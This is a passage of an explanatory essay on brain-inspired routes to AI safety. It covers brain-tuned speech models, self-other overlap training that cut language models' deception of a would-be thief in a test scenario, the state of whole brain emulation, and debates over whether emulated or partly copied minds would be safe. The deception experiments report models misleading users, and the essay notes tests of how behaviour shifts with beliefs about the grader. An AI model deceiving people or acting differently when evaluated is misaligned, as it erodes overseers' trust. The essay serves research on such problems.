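Researchers have also trained models of speech and language on brain activity recorded while people listened or read. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) trained models from three families to predict fMRI responses to spoken stories. Mineault and colleagues report that the models then predicted activity in the brain's language areas better, relied less on the sound of speech, and improved at tasks such as speech recognition. A follow-up, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability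 and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025), trained models on data from several people at once, which improved predictions of brain activity by up to 50% and cut the data needed from each new person to a fifth.

In this field, "brain alignment" means how well researchers can predict a person's brain activity from a model's internal activity. It has little to do with alignment in the sense of safety, since a model that scores highly on a story about fraud could still be one that would commit fraud.

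Models can also become more brain-like without being trained on brain data. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) found that training language models to follow written instructions, a standard step in making a chatbot, improved the prediction of brain activity by about 6% on average. The recordings came from small groups, including eight people who read a chapter of a Harry Potter book. According to *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), a survey, the same training also improved the models' knowledge of the world. The better prediction may therefore be partly due to the models being more capable.

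In the experiment most directly related to safety, which Mineault and colleagues cite, fine-tuning language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions produced no significant benefit. They suggest there may have been too little data, which is plausible but would also be a convenient explanation if the method did not work. They say nobody has yet clearly shown a safety-relevant gain from fine-tuning on brain data.

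Brain recordings also capture less information than speech, which carries about 39 bits per second. The best fMRI result in the roadmap's survey recovered about 7 bits per second, and implanted electrodes reached about 13 in one speech experiment. Recording brains therefore makes most sense for things that people can't or won't report, such as malice or a hidden motive. A model trained on those recordings might learn something about aims that it couldn't learn from text, but the experimenters would first need a way to tell when volunteers were being malicious.

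### Self-other overlap and deception

A method called self-other overlap is aimed directly at deception. It borrows an idea from research on empathy, where some of the same brain areas respond when people feel pain and when they watch somebody else in pain. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) applies this idea to language models without using any brain recordings. The researchers give a model pairs of prompts, one about the model itself and one about another person, and record its internal activity for each. Training then reduces the difference between the two, for example the average squared difference over $n$ units:

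$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{self}} - a_i^{\text{other}}\right)^2$$

In the main test, one of two rooms holds a valuable object that the model is meant to keep. A would-be thief asks the model which room to go to, and sending the thief to the room without it counts as deception. The researchers trained each of three models five times, which took about 65 minutes in total, and tested every version on 250 examples. Mistral 7B's rate of deception fell from 73.6% to 17.2%, Gemma 2 27B's from 100% to 9.3%, and that of a 78-billion-parameter model from 100% to 2.7%.

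These large effects have at least two possible explanations. The models may have become less willing to mislead people, or they may have become worse at separating the thief's point of view from their own and named the room they would choose themselves. Either change would make the models look honest in this scenario. A test in which the truthful answer differs from the model's own choice would distinguish between the two. Many decent people would lie to a thief, so a lower rate of lying is evidence of less deception but not necessarily of better values.

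Ordinary training can reduce deception too. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) used reinforcement learning over whole conversations and reported 77.6% less deception than in other instruction-tuned models. Mistral's drop under self-other overlap was also about 77%, but the tasks were too different to conclude that the methods work equally well. The 2025 study used a better measure of deception, tracking how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth, which also detects misleading but true statements. Across four tasks, this measure correlated with human ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for counting falsehoods.

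A fair comparison would train one copy of a model with self-other overlap and another on honest answers to the same prompts, then test both on unfamiliar kinds of deception. It should also vary what the models believe about their grader, as in the promise-keeping tests of OpenAI's o3. Overlap training might fail this test, but it comes closest of these methods to measuring something about a system's aims.

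Zador and colleagues warn that systems designed to model emotion or social understanding could manipulate users. A model that accurately represents a person's fears could use that ability to comfort them or to sell them something.

### Whether closer copies did better

The gains from different studies can't be ranked against each other, because the networks, pictures and attacks differ. Several studies did compare a closer copy with a looser one under the same conditions:

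| What the network copies | Closer copy | Looser copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of V1 | Neuron-like noise | Plain noise | 9.5% right under PGD, compared with 0.05% or less |
| Structure of V1 | Filters with the mix of properties found in monkeys | Filters with an even mix | Closer copy more robust |
| Early vision | Stages before V1 included | V1 only | Closer copy more robust |
| Activity in monkeys' brains | Three visual areas | One visual area | No gain from the closer copy |
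| Activity in human brains | Detailed responses | Coarse pattern of similarities | Coarse pattern enough for a similar kind of gain |

The noise result comes from Su and Kempe, who found that none of the V1 front end's parts gave meaningful robustness by itself. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness in CNNs with V1-like Front-ends* (2023) supports the second row, and *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision* supports the third. Within this family of designs, copying more of the structure helped, as one would expect when several parts have to work together and nobody knows which details matter. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) also reports a benefit from brain-like variation in responses. Yet the wavelet front end, which uses plain noise and no measurements from animals, beat the closest copy that Su and Kempe tested.

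The results for brain activity are different. Jain and colleagues used only one of their matching methods to compare matching one visual area with matching three. The only significant gains came from matching the inferior temporal cortex alone, for two of the 19 kinds of damage. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network showed a similar pattern of gains when matched only to the coarse geometry of human brain responses, roughly which groups of pictures the brain keeps apart. Their explanation is that later visual areas arrange their responses so that different objects are easy to separate. If they are right, engineers could train networks for that arrangement directly, without brain recordings.

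Training on human similarity judgements and training for self-other overlap copy even less of the brain. Muttenthaler and colleagues imitated people's answers, and overlap training took only an idea about empathy. Researchers have not compared either method with one that copies the brain more closely under the same conditions, so the table has no row for aims. An experiment could train a model to match recordings of people deciding whether to deceive someone, then compare it with overlap training and ordinary honesty training.

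## Attempts to emulate whole brains

Networks trained on brain recordings copy at most a few properties of a brain, while whole brain emulation researchers try to reproduce a nervous system neuron by neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on this. Their results are case reports on a handful of animals, which show what particular teams achieved with the data they had but provide little evidence of what better data would allow.

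### Scanning a brain and finding its rules

Emulating a brain requires knowing its structure and the rules by which its neurons compute and change. To map the structure, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the pictures and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the places where it has split one neuron or merged two. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

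Electron microscopes show shapes but very little chemistry. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells it up to about twenty times, so an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. They can also dye chosen proteins in the swollen tissue.

The rules for how neurons and synapses behave are harder to get, because a dead brain has no activity to observe. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, sorts these rules by timescale. Within milliseconds, a neuron combines its inputs and either fires or doesn't, and biologists have had good equations for this for decades. Over minutes and hours, synapses get stronger or weaker, and over days and weeks they form and disappear. Animals learn through these slower changes. Nobody can follow them closely in a living brain, because imaging a synapse in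 enough detail destroys it. Most models therefore leave them out, so they can react but can't learn.

### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Biologists published a map of the neurons' connections in 1986, after 15 years of work, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation from it. Computing power isn't the obstacle, since according to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

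The map of the worm's nervous system showed which neurons connect, but not whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell, or how strongly. If each of 300 neurons could either excite or inhibit the cells it connects to, the same map would fit $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, different circuits. Biologists have since identified many of the worm's chemical signals, ruling out most of these circuits, but they have measured the electrical properties of only a few of its neurons. Most of the neurons signal through gradual changes in voltage rather than pulses.

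Davy Deng, a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. In a 2023 experiment that supports this, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the head of the worm *C. elegans* and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often spread differently from what the wiring diagram predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. This is better evidence than the lack of a worm emulation, since few people have tried to build one.

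The worm's neurons are also hard to record because its body twists as it crawls. The best recordings cover about half of them for a few minutes, so researchers combine data from many worms. But Zanichelli and colleagues cite findings that up to 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so a combined model may not match any actual worm.

BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, is among the most complete models so far. It contains 136 neurons, each divided into pieces less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel (the pores that let charged atoms through). The team checked five neurons against electrical recordings and used them as templates for the rest. The team didn't know the strengths of the synapses, so it used a program to adjust them until the network's activity resembled recordings from worms. The network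 drives 96 muscles in a simulated body, and the body's senses feed back into the network. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical.

The team tested the network by comparing how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons rose and fell together in the model and in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, a typical error of $\sqrt{0.076} \approx 0.28$ on a scale from −1 to 1. This is a loose match, and it is more a fit than a prediction because the team had tuned the model to recordings of this kind. The model leaves out more than half of the neurons, all the neuropeptides (small proteins that act as slower signals) and all learning.

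Instead of modeling the biology, another group trained ordinary neural networks to predict worms' recorded activity. With data from 284 worms, the networks could predict about 20 time steps, or 14 seconds. Doubling the data divided the error by 1.57. Predicting 180 steps, nine times as many, would require doubling the data about 4.9 times, since $1.57^{4.9} \approx 9$. That is roughly 30 times the data, or 8,400 worms. Even if this worked, the result would be a simulation of the worm rather than an emulation.

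### The fruit fly

In 2024 a large collaboration published the connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The proofreading had taken 33 person-years. Philip Shiu, a co-author of Zanichelli's report, and his colleagues turned the map into a working model the same year. Each of its roughly 127,400 neurons has a voltage $V_i$ that leaks back towards a resting value $V_0$ and responds to an input $g_i$:

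$$\tau\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - V_0) + g_i$$

Here $\tau$ sets how fast the voltage leaks away. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. If neuron $j$ fires, the input to neuron $i$ changes by

$$\Delta g_i = W s_j n_{ij}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ in the map and $s_j$ is $+1$ if neuron $j$ excites other cells and $-1$ if it inhibits them. A neuron with 20 synapses onto another therefore pushes it ten times as hard as one with two. The team inferred the signs from earlier predictions of which chemical each neuron releases.

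$W$ is the same for every synapse in the brain, and it was the only number the team fitted. They chose it so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron for the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then switched neurons on and off in the model and compared the effects with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. The model also correctly suggested that a certain type of taste neuron inhibits feeding.

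An accuracy of 91% is impressive for a model with one fitted parameter, and it is good evidence that much of what these circuits do is determined by which neurons connect and whether each connection excites or inhibits. But most of the predictions were about two well-studied behaviours, feeding and cleaning the antennae. The 91% would also be easier to interpret with a baseline. If most neurons had no effect on a behaviour, always guessing "no effect" would score well too. The model also simplifies the biology. Its neurons fire only when they receive input, while many real neurons fire without it. It leaves out direct electrical links between cells, treats dopamine as ordinary excitation, and keeps its synapses fixed.

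The fly model seems to have done better than the worm models partly because its test was easier. Researchers tested whether particular neurons affect particular actions, whereas a worm emulation is supposed to behave like a worm.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modeled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They fixed the connections according to partial maps and trained the unknown properties of each cell type until the network could detect motion in film clips. The network then reproduced known responses of real neurons, such as some cells' preference for movement in one direction. Its performance depended strongly on having the right connections and on whether each one was correctly set to excite or inhibit. But the team had to know that the circuit detects motion before they could train the model. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the challenge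 is to do this for a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do.

Eon Systems' simulated fly, which walks and grooms itself, has the same number of neurons as the 2024 map of a fly's brain. That map leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which contains the circuits that move the legs, so some other program must have turned the brain model's output into steps. Walking is also weak evidence that the brain model is faithful, because other teams have made simulated flies walk and fly using ordinary neural networks trained on the movements of real flies. A better test would be to scramble the model's wiring and see which behaviours disappear. The model copied the connections of one fly's brain but not its ability to form memories.

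### Zebrafish, mice and people

A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent body, so researchers can record most of its brain at once. A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours, then preserved and scanned the same animal's brain. Schons expected the finished wiring map in 2026. It would let modellers compare a vertebrate's wiring with activity recorded from the same animal. This matters because training on recordings from two other larvae hadn't improved predictions for this one.

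A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest densely mapped piece of it is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have proofread only a small fraction of these neurons. A model of this region has less than 1% of the neurons in a whole mouse brain. Schons puts the model at 50,000 neurons, while the Allen Institute gives 230,000, probably because most of the neurons in the larger count are simplified ones.

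The US National Institutes of Health plans to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. In 2023, a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete map would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough, partly because PATHFINDER, a Google program, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 still leaves about $90–260 million, so reaching $100 million in total would require further savings, perhaps from a method that marks each neuron with its own combination of proteins. Elsewhere in the essay, he estimates that a first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions, which seems easier to defend. The McGovern Institute reports estimates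 of another 10 to 15 years.

Recording neural activity will lag behind mapping the brain. Researchers can record about a million mouse neurons at once, little more than 1% of the brain, so they would have to infer how the rest behave from those neurons' structure and chemistry. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece mapped down to individual connections is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China nevertheless ran a model with 86 billion neurons. Using 14,000 graphics chips, they took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show single cells, so the model doesn't copy any person's actual connections. It also gave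 each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number.

### Costs and dates

Schons's estimates for convincing emulations assume that each smaller animal succeeds first:

| Brain | Date | Cost | His allowance for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | Three to eight years from 2026 | About $100 million | None given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
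| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

The Allen Institute also gives three to eight years for the fly and the fish, but it was reporting on the project that Schons led, so its estimate isn't independent support. The human figure depends on prices continuing to fall, because at current prices Schons puts the first human wiring map alone at about $100 billion. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would behave like a generic member of the species, without any particular person's memories or character.

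In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated computer prices and concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if modelling each neuron's electrical behaviour captures enough detail. They thought computing power and funding for scanning were most likely to limit large emulations, and saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. Eighteen years later, worm and fly models mainly lack data about how neurons behave, which faster computers can't supply. Dates based on computing trends are therefore best read as the earliest possible dates.

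The LessWrong memo predicts that artificial general intelligence will arrive before human brain emulation, and that even with its help, emulating a human brain will take at least six months, and more probably over a year. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and a careful team would test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain.

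### The chips needed for one human emulation

The same memo estimates that running one human emulation at normal speed would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. The calculation starts from a model with 170 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons, each neuron divided into five parts, that updates everything 10,000 times a second. A synapse needs about 80,000 operations a second and a neuron about 3.45 million:

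$$1.7\times10^{14}\times 8\times10^{4} \;+\; 8.6\times10^{10}\times 3.45\times10^{6} \;\approx\; 1.4\times10^{19}$$

An H100 can do about $6.7\times10^{13}$ operations of the required kind per second, so the arithmetic alone would need roughly 200,000 chips. But neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so nearly all of the synapse updates would change nothing. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives could reduce the total computation by a factor of 10 to 50.

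Memory then becomes the limit, because the computer has to store the state of every synapse even while it is idle. With the extra variables needed for learning, and some numbers stored less precisely, the total is about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes:

$$\frac{3.5\times10^{15}}{8\times10^{10}} \approx 44{,}000$$

The memo rounds this to 40,000. The figures of 20,000 and 10,000 assume that the weakest synapses are deleted until the total falls to about two petabytes and one petabyte, respectively. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work without those synapses.

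The author wrote the memo with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, and describes the appendices, one of which contains the full calculation, as "mostly Claude-written". The arithmetic is correct, but the main text says that deleting synapses could lower its estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, when the appendix had already counted that saving to get the lower figures. Without that saving, 40,000 chips is nearer the minimum than the maximum. At $2 per chip per hour, 40,000 chips would cost $80,000 an hour.

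Schons also mentions 20,000 chips for a human brain, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates draw on the same project's research and he seems to assume simpler neurons.

### How much understanding emulation needs

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesized that people could emulate a brain without understanding the whole system, and this has become a common argument for emulation. The fly model from Shiu's team gives the hypothesis some support, because the right neurons responded even though the team hadn't programmed in a theory of feeding.

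But the 2008 roadmap also states that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". The approach assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level the details stop affecting the larger behaviour. A physicist can predict how a laser's light grows and fades without following each atom, but in a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep affecting large ones. If brains had no scale separation at any level, emulation would be infeasible.

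Most of the experts Sandberg and Bostrom polled at their workshop put the level of detail needed to emulate a brain somewhere between simple firing neurons and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside each part of a cell. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* estimates that the simple version needs $10^{18}$ operations a second and the chemical one $10^{25}$. Not knowing which details matter therefore leaves the computing requirement uncertain by a factor of ten million.

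An engineer who doesn't know which parts of an organism matter can sometimes copy all of them, but researchers emulating a brain can't, because every scanning method misses some things. Expansion microscopy can currently show up to about 20 kinds of protein in one piece of tissue, and Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels. Researchers have to choose the labels before the scan, and they can't add one later if it turns out to matter, because the scan destroys the brain.

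Learning makes the choice harder because an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might pass a short test and then gradually become unlike the original, which would matter to anyone who had to trust it. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can similarly impair new memory formation in people who can still hold a conversation. With artificial silk, too, the right protein makes a poor thread if the spinning process is wrong.

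Emulation may not require a theory of the mind, but it still requires knowing which physical details produce the mind's behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues propose identifying these details in worms, fish and flies, by collecting data on wiring, activity and chemistry from the same animals and testing which details a model can leave out. The answers may not carry over completely to people, because a model of a person has to include learning, which a model that predicts when a fly will feed can ignore.

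## Arguments over the safety of emulated and partly copied minds

An accurate emulation of a particular person, including how that person learns, would not necessarily deserve trust. People who study the risks of AI have argued about this since at least 2009. With no emulated person to observe, they rely on reasoning, small polls and what we know about ordinary people, who are the best available guide to how an accurate copy would behave.

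### The case for emulating people first

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, of the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that emulated people could help build safe AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on their joint work, Salamon said they did not expect a world of emulations to last, because if human researchers can design artificial general intelligence, emulated researchers on fast computers can design it sooner. Salamon and Shulman thought the transition to artificial general intelligence would probably go better with emulations in charge of the work.

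One argument for the safety of emulations was that they would have roughly the values of the people they copied, and psychologists already know a lot about people. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011) suggests using this knowledge in advance to select people for scanning and to design institutions that reward emulations for behaving well. An operator could also test an emulation in many situations, restarting it each time from the same saved state, which no employer can do with a person. Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might rule this out.

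Speed was the other main reason. Salamon said that the United States had been four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. If a project had the same lead in brain emulation, and its emulations could think a thousand times as fast as people, it would have 4,000 years of thinking time to spend on safety. Fast emulations would also get less computing done for each hour they spent thinking, which Salamon expected to favour theory over brute force.

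The 2026 LessWrong memo on emulation undermines the larger speed estimates. In the detailed brain model it considers, the computer updates every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of the brain's time. To run $N$ times as fast as a living brain, it has to finish each update in $100/N$ microseconds. With 20,000 chips, the arithmetic alone takes about 11 microseconds, so

$$N < \frac{100}{11} \approx 9$$

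and the time that chips need to exchange signals reduces this to about five. The four-year lead would then be worth 20 years of thinking, which is still useful but much less than 4,000. Specialised chips or a simpler brain model might do better.

Salamon also described how a world of emulations could go badly. Competition for work might remove human traits that don't make a worker more productive, and a dictator could reset anyone whose opinions had drifted. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, argued that competition would also favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, or they might solve global coordination problems that ordinary people cannot.

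### Bostrom's three objections

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom doubted three supposed benefits of emulation. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, summarises his reasoning.

The first benefit is that people would understand the performance of emulations better than that of a new kind of AI. Bostrom objected that this knowledge covers only unmodified human minds. Psychology is a much poorer guide to an emulation that has been edited to be cleverer or more obedient. Unlike the brain, an AI can also be designed from the start to be easy to understand.

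Another argument for emulations is that they would inherit human values. Bostrom replied that preserving a person's values might require a more exact copy than preserving the ability to do useful work. If so, a company could have an emulation that writes good software before anyone could make one with the original person's conscience, and it would have a commercial reason to stop there. He added that humans are often not very nice, so human nature may not be a desirable template.

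The last supposed benefit is a slower transition to superintelligence, which would give people more time to react. The argument is that the first emulations might be only faster and more numerous than people, not much cleverer. Bostrom thought it unclear whether this would slow the transition. A slow transition would also make competition among several powers more likely, which he thought was bad.

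Even if emulation itself went well, people might still face the arrival of a more powerful purpose-built AI later. Let $p$ be the chance of disaster if purpose-built AI comes first, $q_1$ the chance of disaster when emulations arrive, and $q_2$ the chance of disaster in the later transition from emulations to purpose-built AI. Emulating people first is safer only if

$$(1-q_1)(1-q_2) > 1-p$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 30% and $q_1$ is 10%. Then $q_2$ has to be below about 22%, so emulations would have to reduce the danger of purpose-built AI by more than a quarter just to offset the danger they add.

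Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that emulated minds could help make AI safe. People would probably choose unusually able and ethical candidates for the first scans, and the emulations could work on AI safety faster than anyone else. Psychiatrists could screen them for antisocial tendencies. One bad emulation would be unlikely to seize power at once, since billions of human-level minds already exist and none has managed it. But Eth also cites the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy run by emulations, in which employers would copy the most profitable workers, who might not be the most ethical. Competition might also lead firms to neglect safeguards.

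Bostrom accepted some of these advantages. Emulations would already be fast and numerous when the new AI arrived, so it would have less of an edge over them than over us. Overall, he judged that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the two transitions together is unclear. He thought emulation made more sense for anyone pessimistic about people's chances of learning to control AI without it.

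### Why a partial copy could be worse than none

Bostrom and Eth both consider brain-inspired AI more dangerous than either purpose-built AI or an accurate emulation. Engineers could build such a system by copying the features of the brain that produce intelligence without knowing exactly how they work. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom compares this to copying a classmate's exam answers, which may be right even if the student doesn't understand them. The system would therefore be capable but hard to inspect. It might also lack the compassion that restrains most people, because engineers could make a machine that plans or writes programs without copying compassion.

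Bostrom expects attempts at emulation to pass through a similar stage, in which the technology would probably produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before it could preserve a person's beliefs, desires and personality.

Brain injuries provide some evidence that a brain can lose much of its decency while keeping most of its competence. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two adults who had damage to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, from before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic mental abilities, but they lied and stole and showed little remorse. We can't tell from two patients how often this happens, and their injuries were not much like the errors of a brain scan.

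Eth drew the relationship between an AI's safety and its likeness to the brain as a J-shaped curve that combines two effects. As an AI becomes more like a brain, it becomes messier and harder to align with whatever values its designers choose, which steadily lowers safety. When the likeness is very close, the AI starts to have human values of its own, which raises safety steeply.

Eth's curve has no numbers, but an invented function with the same shape makes it easier to examine. Let $s$ be likeness to a human brain, from 0 for purpose-built AI to 1 for a perfect emulation, and let safety be

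$$S = 0.5(1-s) + s^8$$

The first term is the safety from clean design, and the second is the safety from human values. $S$ is 0.50 at $s=0$, falls to about 0.21 at $s=0.67$, and rises to 1 at $s=1$. A copy has to be about 91% like a brain to be as safe as an AI that copied nothing.

That last figure comes almost entirely from the exponent 8, which has no evidence behind it. Other exponents give very different advice:

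| Exponent | Lowest safety | Likeness at the lowest point | Likeness needed to match purpose-built AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | Any |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

If the exponent is 1, every step towards copying the brain makes AI safer and partial copies are no problem, but if it is 30, even a 95% likeness is much worse than copying nothing.

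The function gives a perfect emulation a safety of 1, but a perfect copy of a person is only as safe as that person would be in the same position. If that person's safety were 0.4 on this scale, no degree of copying would be as safe as purpose-built AI.

The steep rise also fits badly with Eth's other argument that small mistakes in an emulation may be tolerable because brains are resilient to small disturbances. If he is right, the curve should be nearly flat close to $s=1$, but in the invented function, a copy that is 95% accurate has a safety of only 0.69.

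A single scale of likeness also doesn't show which parts of the brain the engineers copied. Two systems could both be 60% like a brain, even if one learned like a human but had no human motives and the other had human motives but learned artificially. They would be at the same point on the curve, and so be rated equally safe. Eth puts a copy of a generic human brain between brain-inspired AI and emulation, and Schons expects the first human emulations to be of this kind, so the curve's accuracy in that region matters a lot.

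### Would emulation research mostly produce brain-inspired AI?

Salamon's 2011 abstract reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The "vast majority" thought emulation would be a safer way to reach artificial general intelligence. Participants in a workshop after the 2011 summit apparently reached the opposite conclusion. They put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if purpose-built AI came first, but their collective best guess was that people should not speed up work on emulation.

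The two groups answered different questions. Emulation may be the better technology to have first, but funding it may still do harm. Timing decided the matter in 2011, because participants thought that pushing emulation technology would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. Neither result is strong evidence, since both came from small groups of people who already shared an interest in the subject, and the 2011 report notes many shortcomings in how it collected opinions. An attendee at one of these early workshops also recalled that people there hoped for emulation mainly because they feared a sudden leap in AI, rather than because they were optimistic about emulation itself.

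Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) still describes emulation as a possible source of software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human" brains.

Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs powerful computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which also help people build brain-inspired AI. At a workshop described in Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Randal Koene, who leads the foundation, also raised the worry that emulation research might reveal the insight that makes superintelligence possible.

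Critics of emulation research think it will most likely lead to partly copied minds. Researchers will be able to copy parts of a brain before they can copy a whole one, and AI companies are well placed to find uses for the parts. Missing data make the problem worse. When researchers can't measure some property of the neurons, they can train the model until it performs well, as Lappalainen's group did with the fly's visual system. This is harmless in a model of a fly, but in a model of a person, the training would reward whatever made the model competent, whether or not a human brain works that way. The model might seem human for half a minute, then become less so as its artificial learning rules changed it.

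The invented curve shows how much depends on finishing. A project that stalls at a likeness of 0.8 leaves the world with a safety of about 0.27, compared with 0.5 for purpose-built AI. If $p$ is now the project's chance of reaching a perfect copy, it is worth starting only if

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times 0.27 > 0.5$$

which requires a chance of about 32% or more. Few people would give a human emulation project odds like that today.

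However, this argument holds only if partial knowledge of brains gives AI developers a large boost, and the history of AI provides little support for that. Backpropagation and the transformer owe almost nothing to recordings from brains, and the Human Brain Project produced no notable AI system. The LessWrong memo's rough estimate is that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The critics can answer that neuroscience hasn't advanced far enough yet, and that a project close to success would reveal much more that AI developers could use. They may be right, but the danger would then arise mainly late in the project, when people could still decide to stop.

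Some kinds of brain research might also help safety more than capability. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues that mapping connectomes is one of them. He divides the brain into two parts. He thinks the cortex and a few other regions run general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem, older structures deep in the brain, mostly do other things, including generating the signals that make some experiences rewarding.

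A map of the cortex would mainly record what one brain had learned, much as a weights file records what a neural network has learned, and would reveal little about the algorithm that did the learning. According to Byrnes, the hypothalamus contains hundreds of small circuits, each with its own job, and nobody can work out what they do without knowing how they connect. A brain map would therefore help people understand motivation more than it would help them build powerful learners.

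Byrnes doubts that emulation will come first. He argues that researchers have to understand a brain's learning algorithms to decide which details a model can leave out, and by then somebody could build a brain-like AI without emulating anyone. If complete human connectomes already existed at that point, the two might arrive close together, but he lists reasons why emulation could still lag by years. For example, an adult's memories might be hard to translate into a format that suits a computer chip.

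Eth similarly recommended a different technology, very small probes that could measure activity inside living neurons, because he thought emulation would need them and brain-inspired AI probably would not. Both proposals depend on guessing correctly who will use a technology and for what. Byrnes admits that the most anyone can hope for in such forecasts is to do better than chance.

### Copying only the motives

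Byrnes's division of the brain suggests an alternative to copying a whole person. Engineers could find out how the brain produces compassion, guilt and the desire for approval, and build those motives into an otherwise artificial mind. He wants researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem, especially how they produce human social instincts, well before they understand the cortex, because otherwise people will have powerful learning algorithms without knowing how to make them care about anyone. He says neuroscience is doing the reverse, since nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and other learning regions.

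This approach applies principle extraction to values, and it avoids the cost of emulation and some known human faults. But envy and vengefulness may share circuits with the instincts worth copying. Byrnes himself is also seriously concerned that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, which would limit what researchers can learn from animal experiments.

It is also unclear how an inborn circuit could become linked to the right ideas. A simple circuit might respond to the sound of crying, but it can't contain the concept of a pensioner who has lost her savings to a swindler, because people learn what pensions are years after birth. Most people feel sorry for her anyway. Unless engineers find out how this happens, an AI with a copied circuit might respond only to crying.

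Byrnes's argument matters most if powerful AI resembles the brain. In 2023 he expected language models to level off before they could radically transform the world. They have improved greatly since then, so engineers may need a way to give social motives to systems that don't learn as a brain does. Self-other overlap training is a small attempt at this.

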